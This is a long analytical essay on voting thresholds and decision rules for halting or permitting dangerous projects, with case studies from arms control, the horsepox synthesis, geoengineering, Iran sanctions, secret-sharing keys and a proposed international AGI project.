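Unanimity needs no enforcement because a pause never binds a laboratory that voted against it. But all five laboratories favour a pause only once in 32 proposals, so the group gives up five sixths of the value it would get from majority rule.

Requiring four votes instead of three makes defiance more tempting. An outvoted laboratory still loses 6, but the group passes fewer worthwhile pauses, so staying in it is worth less. Maggi and Morelli prove that a group unable to sustain its best majority rule should go straight to unanimity. They also show that giving all the power to one member is harder to sustain than the best majority rule. In this example, the other four gain from the director's decisions as often as they lose, so they have no reason to obey an unwelcome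 one.

Even with a δ of 0.9, a laboratory that stood to lose more than about 10 from a particular pause would defy it. Decisions about dangerous technologies often have stakes this high, so majority rule is hardest to sustain where a veto can do the most harm. This may help explain why so many arms control bodies work by consensus. The model also predicts that groups will keep unanimity for sensitive questions and use majorities for technical ones, as the European Union does.

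With a δ of 0.8, compensating each outvoted laboratory with a payment of 1.5 after it complies would reduce its loss to 4.5, just low enough to keep it in the pause. The payment is small enough that the winners would rather make it than lose the group, and that supporters would not pretend to be opponents to collect it. But members who care very little about the future would not keep such promises, and unanimity would again be the only rule that works.

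The advantage of unanimity also depends on the default. In this example, the laboratories are free to work unless they all agree to pause, so a pause is self-enforcing. If the research is instead banned until all five agree to allow it, a laboratory that wants to start may have to wait years because one other member refuses. It then has the same reason to defy the group as an outvoted member under majority rule, so the ban still needs enforcement.

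### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, promising not to make nuclear weapons. Article X of the treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors demanded access to two sites where they suspected it was hiding nuclear waste. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

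The following year, the United States offered something close to the compensation in Maggi and Morelli's model. North Korea would freeze its plutonium production, and in return an international consortium would build it two power reactors and supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The freeze lasted about eight years. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, and the oil shipments stopped soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

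By early 2003, both sides of the compliance condition favoured North Korea leaving the treaty. The United States was preparing to invade Iraq and had described both countries as part of an "axis of evil", so a bomb that might deter an attack was highly valuable. Staying in the treaty was worth less than before because the oil shipments had stopped and the reactors were years behind schedule. A government that fears an invasion may also give little weight to benefits many years away.

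An observer can't measure these values, and the same events fit a less hopeful account. If North Korea was already working on enrichment while the oil was arriving, the incentives may only have changed its route to a bomb. The model explains why a country might leave, but it doesn't show whether a better offer would have kept North Korea in.

The case also shows that requiring every member's consent does not ensure that members will keep complying. North Korea had joined the treaty by choice. In the model, members vote and act in the same round, so a member that has just consented has no reason to defect. But treaty members have to keep complying for decades, and a government that gained from joining in 1985 could still gain from leaving in 2003.

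The threatened punishment was weak too. Maggi and Morelli note that a threat to end all cooperation after one defection is hard to believe, since the remaining members would hurt themselves by carrying it out. They suggest expelling the defector instead, but expulsion from a treaty is little punishment for a country already leaving it. Serious penalties had to come from the Security Council, where China and Russia had vetoes. The Council did nothing about the withdrawal in 2003 and imposed sanctions on the nuclear programme only after the 2006 test.

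Of the about 190 countries that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Most of the others either don't want nuclear weapons or expect to lose more than they would gain by building them.

### The principle of conformity

Self-interest is a weaker restraint on a scientist who has one dangerous result to publish and expects no later decisions with the same group. Bostrom and colleagues therefore appeal to the scientist's conscience. Under their principle of conformity, people who want to serve the common good and could carry out or block a project alone should become more reluctant to do so. They should be just reluctant enough that, if everyone did the same, the group would no longer act or block too often.

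One way to follow the principle is for members to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They may then agree, but they may also still disagree. They may not know who else can act, and consulting others about a dangerous secret can spread it.

Members who can't talk to one another can discount their own estimates instead. A careful bidder avoids the winner's curse by bidding less than the object seems to be worth. Similarly, someone considering a risky project should ask what it would be worth if their estimate were the most favourable in the group.

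Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a member's estimate of a project's value should be before the member acts, assuming that projects are as likely to be good as bad and that members' errors vary as widely as the projects' true values. A single decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero. With two independent actors, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations of a member's error. With four, each should act only if it is above 1 standard deviation.

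If four members each act whenever they estimate a project's value above zero, at least one of them will carry out a harmful project with a true value of −1 about half the time. Raising the bar to 1 reduces this to 8.8% of the time, but all four would then hold back from a worthwhile project with a true value of +1 about 6% of the time, instead of almost never. The right bar depends on how many people could act, and experiments suggest that people adjust too little for this.

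The remaining way is to let others decide. A member can follow an existing law or custom, or propose a majority vote and respect the result. Where a vote is impossible, the member can imagine one and act only if most of those able to carry out the project would approve. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". A scientist can withhold a result while still believing, and even arguing, that the others are wrong to oppose its publication.

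In 1974, American microbiologists similarly stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The moratorium held until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, broadly agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

### The virus from a mail-order kit

In 2016 David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta made horsepox virus from pieces of DNA they had ordered for about $100,000. Horsepox seems to be extinct in nature and doesn't make people ill, but the method could also be used to make its relative smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. The American drug company Tonix paid for the work, hoping to turn horsepox into a safer smallpox vaccine. Tonix announced the vaccine on 2 March 2017 (Koblentz 2018, *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*), and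 the journal *PLOS ONE* published the method in January 2018.

NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) and Lentzos's *How do we control dangerous biological research?* (2018) describe several people and organisations that could have stopped the work or its publication.

| Who | What they could have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tonix | Refused to pay | Paid, without knowing that a natural sample existed |
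| DNA supplier | Refused the order | Sold the pieces |
| University and Canadian authorities | Withheld approval | Found that the work followed the rules |
| US government | Reviewed the project | Had no power to, since its rules didn't list horsepox and covered only work it funded |
| WHO smallpox committee | Objected beforehand | Heard about the virus in November 2016, after Evans had made it |
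| Scientific journals | Rejected the paper | Two declined it, and a third accepted it |

The synthesis is uncertain evidence of the unilateralist's curse, because nobody knows how many other teams could have made the virus and chose not to. The publication of the paper is better evidence. At least one of the journals that declined it mentioned biosecurity, and Inglesby (2018) points out in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that authors need only one willing journal. If three journals each had an independent 80% chance of rejecting a dangerous paper, at least one would accept it about 49% of the time.

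Evans's team could reasonably say that they deferred to existing institutions. Noyce and Evans report in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018) that they obtained all the approvals their university required, commissioned a legal review and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. Evans also told a WHO working group in 2015 about talks with a company interested in making a pox virus.

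But much of the Canadian review concerned the safe handling of a horse virus, whereas Inglesby thought the main danger was information that could help someone anywhere in the world make smallpox. Evans himself said the authorities may not have fully understood the significance of the work. Bostrom and colleagues had already warned that if scientists in each country defer only to their own country's laws, the most permissive country decides for everyone.

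Better sharing of information might have prevented the synthesis. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a natural sample of horsepox. Evans asked about it in 2014 but didn't pursue the request because he worried that restrictions on the sample might later stop Tonix from selling a vaccine. Tonix's chief executive, Seth Lederman, told NPR that he had not known about the sample and would not have wanted to make the virus if he had. He later came to think the synthetic version had commercial advantages.

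The two sides disagreed about how much the paper helped a would-be attacker. Noyce and Evans replied that skilled scientists could already work out the method from earlier publications, while others would lack the training and equipment to use it. They also expected the technique to help researchers design vaccines and cancer treatments. They thought governments should control dangerous viruses rather than the methods for making them. Canada already makes it a crime to possess smallpox, and the WHO recommends that nobody outside the two official laboratories hold more than 20% of its genome.

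Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) had already disputed a similar claim by the journal's review committee, arguing that the team had solved new problems. The horsepox genome has 212,000 base pairs, compared with 7,500 for polio, and its DNA can't produce an infectious virus without another virus. The United States was also already buying a safer smallpox vaccine, and Koblentz found the business case for another one weak. Inglesby added that Tonix could have studied its vaccine without publishing the method. He also rejected the argument that the experiment was useful because it proved the synthesis was possible, since that reasoning would justify creating almost any new danger.

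The critics have the better case on publication. Noyce and Evans describe the design work as tricky and the assembly as inefficient, so a paper explaining how they did it probably gave other skilled teams some help. It is unclear how much, because experts disagreed. Grant McFadden, the poxvirus specialist who chaired the journal's review committee, considered the advance fairly minor, but the synthetic biologist Drew Endy said the paper contained things he would not have known how to do.

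Imagining a vote would not have settled the matter either, because the result would have depended on who voted. The journal's committee of about half a dozen people unanimously supported publication, but it didn't consult outside security experts, several of whom wrote to oppose publication. Poxvirus researchers might have voted to publish the paper, while biosecurity experts would probably have voted to reject it.

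Self-interest also favoured going ahead. An approved vaccine could have earned Tonix a voucher for faster review of another drug, and the company could have sold that voucher for perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. The WHO removed Evans from its smallpox committee in 2017, after he declared his ties to Tonix, but other penalties were light. Koblentz (2020) observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that nobody seemed to notice when Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox.

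### Dissenters who were right

Many people in history have done good by ignoring the majority. Bostrom and colleagues admitted in their 2013 draft that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. It argues that fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and the habit of conforming already hold most people back, and that another rule against acting alone would slow progress further. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons, people should argue about the specific harm instead of appealing to a general rule.

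Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if everyone had conformed. They reply that we may remember successful rebels better than failed ones. They also suggest that past societies may have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse helped to correct the balance, whereas scientists now win prizes for being original and first.

The 2013 draft also considers whether past defiance succeeded by luck. Thousands of successful acts of defiance may be weaker evidence for defiance than they seem, because they may all have depended on a single bet that science would turn out well. If humanity was lucky, people should adopt the principle now. But if the curse still offsets an excess of deference, removing only the curse could make things worse.

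The objection is convincing for most science, but less so for dangerous pathogens. When Semmelweis defied his colleagues, a mistake would have done little harm, and other doctors could have corrected it. Releasing a pathogen can cause harm that nobody can contain or undo. The horsepox case also counts against the essay's claim that people already understand the dangers in such fields, since experts still disagreed about them after the work was published.

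Many of the famous cases fall outside the principle because it assumes that everyone involved wants the common good. Slaveholders opposed Tubman out of self-interest, not because they had honestly misjudged the benefits of freedom. But this exception leaves a loophole, because people who want to act alone can easily persuade themselves that their opponents are selfish.

### Whose votes count?

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Most officials with access to such papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those officials and followed it, he would have kept quiet. One reader of *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* pointed out that some of them had also taken part in the conduct the papers revealed.

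Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have supported the leak. Outsiders can't vote on a secret without learning it, so the 2013 draft suggests imagining what they would choose for the real world if they knew. That would allow Ellsberg's leak, but it also makes the principle much less restrictive. A person who may choose the imaginary voters can usually find a group that agrees. Evans could have chosen poxvirus researchers, and the critics could have chosen security experts. This objection still holds, and the best answer is to decide who gets a vote before anyone has a particular project to defend.

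The 2013 draft also discusses how conformity within a powerful group can harm society. If the bosses of a criminal cartel all conform to one another's wishes, the cartel lasts longer, and society would be better off if one of them broke ranks. Our five laboratories could similarly agree to hide an accident. A rule against acting alone therefore needs an exception for reporting wrongdoing to someone outside the group.

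### Followers and blockers

A majority may also contain much less independent judgement than it seems to. Another reader of the essay imagined a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from one guru. Anything the guru favours then looks like the will of the group, even if the other 10% have all separately concluded that the guru is wrong.

Suppose three of our five laboratories copy a famous director who opposes a project, while the other two independently favour it. The three "no" votes together provide only as much evidence as one. If each independent judgement is wrong 15.9% of the time, as before, the evidence favours the project by 5.3 to 1, so deferring to the majority would be a mistake.

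The example shows that a member should count separate judgements rather than people, which can be difficult from outside. It doesn't refute Bostrom and colleagues, whose case for voting already assumes some independence between judgements. The reader's advice was to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to the original slogan. This works only if dissenters can say what they think without being punished, because a group that discourages independent opinions as well as independent action loses the evidence that makes its vote worth following.

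The principle covers blocking as well as acting, because a government with a veto, or a reviewer who can stop an experiment, can misjudge a project just as easily as someone who wants to act. In the four-member calculation, if any member could block a project, each should do so only if their estimate was below −1. People who invoke the curse often apply it only to those who want to act, which is a selective use of the principle. A group may still want a lower bar for blocking if wrongful approval would be much worse than wrongful refusal, but it has to justify that separately.

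### Where conscience is needed most

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for testing despite signs of side effects, because later trials should catch them. Society also benefits when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think will fail. In such cases, other people can stop a bad idea before it does much damage.

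Armstrong thinks restraint is most needed where those later checks are missing or untested, including cases with small risks of enormous harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Horsepox had all three features, and Armstrong expected the same of future artificial intelligence. This narrower version of the principle avoids most of the objection from history because it would have required little restraint from Semmelweis or Galileo.

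Governments can also make it harder to act alone. After the horsepox paper, the US government and companies that make DNA began considering how to strengthen their screening of orders, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. A laboratory that must buy its DNA from a company that screens orders needs that company's consent. But Noyce and Evans warned in 2018 that laboratories could already buy machines to print the starting material themselves, and that the cost of making genes had fallen about 250-fold in ten years.

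## Can starting and stopping follow different rules?

A group can set one threshold for starting a project and another for stopping it. The five laboratories could require consent from four of them to begin work on the pathogen, but let any two halt it later. This makes most sense when going too far is worse than not going far enough, and when stopping still helps once the work has begun.

### A theorem about cooling the planet

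Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles high in the atmosphere, as volcanoes sometimes do. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo lowered the average surface temperature by about 0.5 °C for a year or two. Doing the same deliberately might cost around $8 billion a year, which a medium-sized economy could pay alone. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, called this a free-driver problem because the country that wants the most cooling can supply it cheaply, and all the others have to live with the result.

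The outcome resembles the unilateralist's curse, but nobody has to be mistaken for it to occur, because each country knows what level of cooling suits it and the levels differ. Weitzman assumes that a voter loses λ for every unit of cooling above their preferred level and 1 − λ for every unit below it. If too much cooling is three times as harmful as too little, λ is 3/4. The best level minimizes the total loss across all voters.

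Weitzman proved that a simple voting rule finds this level. An increase needs at least a share λ of the votes, and a decrease needs only a share 1 − λ. To see why, let F be the share of voters who want the current level or less. A small increase costs each of them λ per unit, while everyone else gains 1 − λ. The average loss therefore changes by

λF − (1 − λ)(1 − F) = F − (1 − λ)

for each unit of increase. An increase reduces the loss only if F is below 1 − λ, which means that more than a share λ of voters want more cooling. By the same calculation, a decrease helps only if more than a share 1 − λ want less. So a small change wins the vote when it reduces the total loss, and when support is exactly at the threshold the change makes no difference to the total. The total loss also has a single valley when plotted against the level of cooling. If no small step improves matters, no large one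 will either.

For example, five countries with equal votes might want 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of cooling. With λ at 3/4, an increase needs four votes and a decrease needs two. At zero, four countries want more, so the level rises to 1. It stays there because only three countries want more and only one wants less.

| Rule | Level chosen | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Any country may act alone | 8 | 18.75 |
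| Majority to raise or lower | 2 | 4.25 |
| Three quarters to raise, one quarter to lower | 1 | 3.50 |
| Unanimity to raise | 0 | 3.75 |

The result is the same wherever the countries start. If they started from 8, two or more would vote for each reduction until the level was down to 1. Under an ordinary supermajority rule, with four votes needed in either direction, the result depends on the starting level. Moving one unit at a time, the countries would stop at 1 if they started from zero, but at 4 if they started from 8.

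The theorem depends heavily on every voter having the same λ and on losses rising linearly. Suppose the country that wants 8 units is facing famine, so it loses ten times as much from each missing unit as the others would. The best level is then 4, but the vote still stops at 1, because the country's greater need gives it no extra votes. Weitzman acknowledged that he could not give these assumptions a strong foundation, but defended them as a starting point.

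The model also leaves out the harm that changing course could cause. If greenhouse gases kept building up while the sunshade was in place, removing it suddenly would bring back all the masked warming within a few years. A quarter of the votes might then be too low a threshold for an abrupt stop, though still reasonable for a gradual one.

Weitzman proposed a world assembly in which countries would vote in proportion to their populations. Increasing geoengineering would take three quarters of the votes, and reducing it would take one quarter. He chose three quarters somewhat arbitrarily, and said that a more cautious person might prefer four fifths and a less cautious one two thirds. India and China each have less than a fifth of the world's people, but together they have more than a third, so they could jointly block any increase and force any reduction.

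A country able to cool the planet alone would give up a great deal by joining an agreement. Weitzman had no good answer to why it would join, except to ask what the alternative was. He thought agreement might be slightly easier to reach than on cutting emissions, because geoengineering is so cheap that countries wouldn't first have to argue about who pays.

### When the two thresholds fit together

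Weitzman's stopping group is two of the five countries because two can also block an increase. If starting needs k consents out of n, the matching threshold for stopping is n − k + 1. Work then continues exactly when at least k members still favour it, whatever the default was.

Other combinations behave differently when opinion is divided. Suppose three of our five laboratories favour the pathogen work and two oppose it:

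| Votes to start | Votes to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four | Four | Whatever is happening now continues |
| Four | Two | The work stops and can't restart |
| Three | Two | Either side can reverse the other |

The last combination needs a further rule, such as a minimum time before a restart, to prevent the laboratories from repeatedly stopping and restarting the project. The first combination protects investments in laboratories that might otherwise close after the next vote, but it also lets work continue after it has lost majority support.

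A low threshold for stopping is useful only while stopping can still prevent harm. Particles fall out of the atmosphere, and a laboratory can destroy its samples. But stopping comes too late once a pathogen has escaped or a journal has published a method, so the rule for starting has to prevent those harms.

### Who can stop an inspection?

Two arms control treaties use opposite defaults for inspecting a country suspected of cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. Under Article IX, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member executive council, or 31 members, vote against it within 12 hours. The council may block an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part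 in the decision.

The nuclear test-ban treaty instead requires 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to approve an inspection within 96 hours. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, which sets out the American view of the treaty, describes this as a compromise between two camps. Supporters of a "red light" wanted inspections to proceed unless the council stopped them, while supporters of a "green light" wanted the council to approve each one, in some cases by two thirds.

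Later decisions in the same inspection follow other rules, according to the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996):

| Decision | If the council does nothing | Votes needed to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: carry out a challenge inspection | It goes ahead | 31 of 41 |
| Test ban: begin an inspection | It doesn't happen | 30 of 51 |
| Test ban: continue after the first progress report | It continues | 26 of 51 |
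| Test ban: drill for radioactive samples | No drilling | 26 of 51 |
| Test ban: extend beyond 60 days | It ends | 26 of 51 |
| Test ban: end early, as the inspectors recommend | It ends | 34 of 51 |

Twenty-two council members can prevent a test-ban inspection from starting by withholding their votes, but halting it after the progress report takes 26 votes. An inspection can therefore continue with 22 to 25 members opposed, even though that much opposition would have kept it from starting. This gives some protection against governments changing their minds under pressure during an inspection. The rule in the last row gives weight to the inspectors' judgement, since it takes two thirds of the council to keep them looking after they think they should leave.

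If each council member independently had a 40% chance of wanting an inspection and otherwise voted against it, a chemical weapons inspection would go ahead about 97% of the time, and a test-ban inspection only about 0.5% of the time. The chemical weapons rule allows more needless inspections in order to miss fewer violations. That is reasonable if a needless inspection mainly wastes time and causes some embarrassment, but less so if a rival could use it to look for military secrets. To reduce that danger, both treaties let the inspected country protect sensitive information unrelated to the suspected violation.

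Nobody has tested either rule in practice. The test-ban treaty is not in force. The OPCW, which carries out the chemical treaty's inspections, reported in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025. Governments had instead asked it to run other kinds of missions, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain.

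A threshold of one may discourage requests because one government is solely responsible for the accusation. The council reviews afterwards whether the accuser abused its right, and can consider making it pay some of the cost. This should deter frivolous requests, but it may also deter a government with good but incomplete evidence. The right to inspect could still deter cheating without being used, though after nearly three decades without a request, a country may not take the threat very seriously.

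Inspectors would also need practical help from the country they came to investigate. By May 2025, 51 members had not told the organisation where its inspectors could enter, and 107 had given it no information about radio frequencies. Inspectors without a place to land may arrive late even though a council can decide in 12 hours.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set a low threshold for restoring sanctions, to protect the governments that had agreed to lift them. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran later broke the agreement, Russia or China would veto any attempt to reimpose them. Resolution 2231, which put the agreement into effect, therefore had the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so a single permanent member could restore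 them with its veto.

Under this procedure, known as snapback, any participant in the agreement could notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. The sanctions then returned unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains that a permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto this resolution. A permanent member that wanted them to stay lifted could not use its veto to stop their return. The WTO made a similar change when it required all its members to agree before they could reject a ruling.

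France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft that would have continued sanctions relief. The draft needed nine votes and received four, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan. Nine countries voted against it and two abstained, according to Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that a second attempt failed by the same margin a week later. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

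The three countries did not need a veto, because the drafts fell five votes short. But reversing the question still decided the outcome, because Russia or China would have vetoed an ordinary resolution imposing sanctions, even with the nine votes needed to pass it.

Russia, China and Iran say that the sanctions never came back. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, sets out the arguments. The three countries argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use the procedure by breaking their own commitments under the agreement, and that the participants had never completed an earlier process for settling disputes. In their view, the whole resolution expired on 18 October 2025, and the old sanctions ended with it. The Europeans replied that they had started the dispute process in January 2020 and had followed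 the resolution exactly.

The wording favours the Europeans. It requires only that a participant believe there has been significant non-performance, and UN inspectors had verified that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was nearly 50 times the agreed limit. But the resolution named no court or other body to settle disagreements over whether a notice was valid.

A similar problem had arisen in August 2020, when the United States tried to use the procedure despite having left the agreement in 2018 (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition*, 2026). In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), the United States argued that the resolution listed it as a participant and that leaving the agreement could not change this. The other participants disagreed, and the sanctions did not return. A group that lets one member trigger a decision needs to settle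 beforehand who counts as a member and who checks that the trigger is valid.

Restoring the sanctions was also easier than running them. A committee of all 15 Council members, helped by a panel of experts, is supposed to oversee them. In September 2026, a day after the nuclear agency's Board voted to report Iran to the Council, Russia and China were opposing efforts to revive the committee, which had no chair and could not work, according to Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). On 17 September they vetoed a draft resolution to extend the experts' mandate for a year, although 11 members supported it. They had also rejected eight candidates for the panel, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

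Britain maintained that the sanctions still bound every country. But governments that consider them void are unlikely to enforce them, and it is harder to know who is breaking them without the experts. The procedure prevented a veto of only one decision, so later ones could still be vetoed.

A time limit may also have affected how the Europeans used their power. They gave notice seven weeks before the resolution, and with it their power to restore the sanctions, was due to expire. Talks with Iran were still going on that month. A member whose right to stop something is about to expire has a reason to use it even if it would rather wait. A permanent right would have removed this pressure, but Iran would have had less reason to sign the agreement because its sanctions relief would never have been secure.

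### Keys that several people hold

A vote works only if people follow the result. For some technologies, a group can instead enforce the threshold with a lock that nobody can open until enough members take part. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons does this with people and procedures. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a mathematical method for doing it.

Shamir's scheme splits a secret number, such as the key to an encrypted file, into n shares. Any k of them are enough to recover the secret, and k − 1 of them reveal nothing about it. It works because two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on.

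Suppose the secret is 8 and any three of five laboratories should be able to recover it. Someone the laboratories trust picks two random numbers, here 5 and 1, and writes the formula

f(x) = 8 + 5x + x²

The value at x = 0 is the secret. The laboratories receive the remainders when the values at x = 1 to 5 are divided by 17. The first gets 14. The second gets 5, because f(2) is 22, and the others get 15, 10 and 7.

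The first three laboratories can recover the secret by calculating 3 × 14 − 3 × 5 + 15 = 42 and taking the remainder after dividing by 17, which is 8. Other groups of three laboratories use different multipliers but get the same answer.

The first two laboratories alone learn nothing about the secret. For each possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one value of the third share would fit with theirs, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely. Real systems use a prime far larger than 17, which makes guessing infeasible.

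The choice of k involves the usual trade-off. Suppose that whenever the group needs the key, each of the five holders has a 10% chance of being unavailable, and that each has a 1% chance of being willing to misuse it. If these chances are independent, the results are:

| Shares needed | Enough holders would misuse the key | Too few holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| Two | 0.1% | 0.05% |
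| Three | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.000005% | 8.1% |
| Five | Almost nil | 41% |

Requiring all five shares would lock the group out two times in five. If misuse and lockout are equally harmful, requiring two shares is best. Three become best once misuse is more than about eight times as bad as a lockout, and four only when it is more than about 7,400 times as bad. As with votes, shared weaknesses limit the protection gained by requiring more shares. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the same software flaw exposes every share at once, the chance of misuse can't fall below 0.1%, however many shares the group requires.

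The same table applies to a key that switches something off, but misuse now means a needless stop, and lockout means that nobody can halt a dangerous process. For a dangerous technology, lockout is usually much worse, so a group might require three or four keys to start and only one or two to stop.

A lock of this kind protects a secret only until someone opens it. Once three laboratories have combined their shares, the computer they used holds the key, and whoever controls that computer can copy the key. The scheme can therefore enforce a rule for starting, but stopping needs another control.

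### From satellites to an international AI project

Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has proposed a project that combines weighted votes, off switches and divided keys. It modelled the project on Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network.

The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, measured by international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1%, and its share could never fall below 50.5% as others joined. But 14 kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), so the United States needed support from at least some European members.

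For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share. If those three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969, and a new agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%.

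A voting threshold that falls over time suits satellite launches, because delay is costly and a bad launch decision does limited damage. It would be a poor rule for permitting the release of something dangerous, because it would reward members who simply waited for the threshold to drop. It is better suited to stopping a project, where a group could require four votes to halt work at once but only two if the doubts remained after a month.

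Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this structure to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project. The note is tentative, and in the footnotes to Forethought's newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, its author reports becoming more doubtful that such a project is desirable at all.

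The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries that keep to the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. This makes deadlock on routine matters very unlikely and gives the country with the strongest AI industry a reason to join. It also delegates routine decisions to one government, with no protection against that government's mistakes.

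Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine), so any four founders could block a release. The United States could also block a release on its own, because the other members together have only 48% of the votes. To approve a release, it would need the agreement of at least five other founders.

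The first of these two requirements may be weaker than it looks. Companies could buy part of the last 23% of shares, but they would not get votes. If companies bought all of it and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is more than two thirds. Only the founders' separate vote would then restrain it, and the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix leaves that vote out. A real treaty based on this design would need to restore it.

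### Off switches and divided weights

Votes would not restrain the United States if it seized the project after the project had produced a decisive advantage. Forethought therefore proposes placing half of the data centres outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut the centres down. It also proposes encrypting the model's weights and splitting the key among the nine founders, so that six would have to cooperate to unlock them. It suggests Shamir's scheme for splitting the key.

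With the same figures as before, requiring six of nine keys makes misuse by the holders almost impossible and locks the group out about 0.8% of the time. But a model has to be unlocked to run, and while it is running, whoever controls the data centre may be able to copy it. Divided keys therefore mainly protect stored copies. A government that had already copied the weights could run them on other computers, where the founders' switches would have no effect.

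The off switches raise the opposite problem, because a single founder might be able to use them in bad faith. It could threaten a shutdown to get cheaper access or a larger share of the profits, just as a member with a veto can demand payment for its consent. A spy or hacker would also have nine targets, and compromising any one of them might be enough to trigger a shutdown.

Requiring more founders to act together would reduce this danger, but would also make a necessary stop less likely. Suppose each founder has a 1% chance of using its switch wrongly in a given period. In a real emergency, each has a 45% chance of using it, because some leaders are unavailable and half of the others hesitate.

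| Founders needed to stop the project | Needless stop | Failure to stop in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One of nine | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Two of nine | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| Four of nine | 0.0001% | 36% |

A stopping rule of four out of nine matches a starting rule of six out of nine, but four is too many if hesitation is common and the emergency is severe. If an emergency is certain to arise in the period, letting one person stop is better than requiring two only if failing to stop is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless stop. If the chance of an emergency is only one in 100, that threshold rises to about 240. Letting one person stop would still be better against a threat to millions of lives, but requiring two would be better if the danger were smaller or bad faith more common.

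A group could get some of the advantages of each by limiting how long a stop lasts. For example, one founder could pause the project for two weeks, and four could extend the pause. If fewer than four agreed, work would resume, and the founder who had called the pause could not call another for some time. A founder acting in bad faith could then delay the project but not block it indefinitely. A review after each pause, like the one in the chemical weapons treaty, would also discourage abuse.

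The newsletter version also mentions a milder arrangement, partly because the United States might refuse the original one. Each founder would own a fixed share of the chips and could destroy that share at any time if it thought others were breaking the agreement. One government acting in bad faith could then remove only its own part of the project. But no single founder could stop the rest of the project, and if the country that had seized control owned most of the chips, the others would lose the computers they needed to compete with it by destroying their shares.

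## Who decides on access to the most capable AI?

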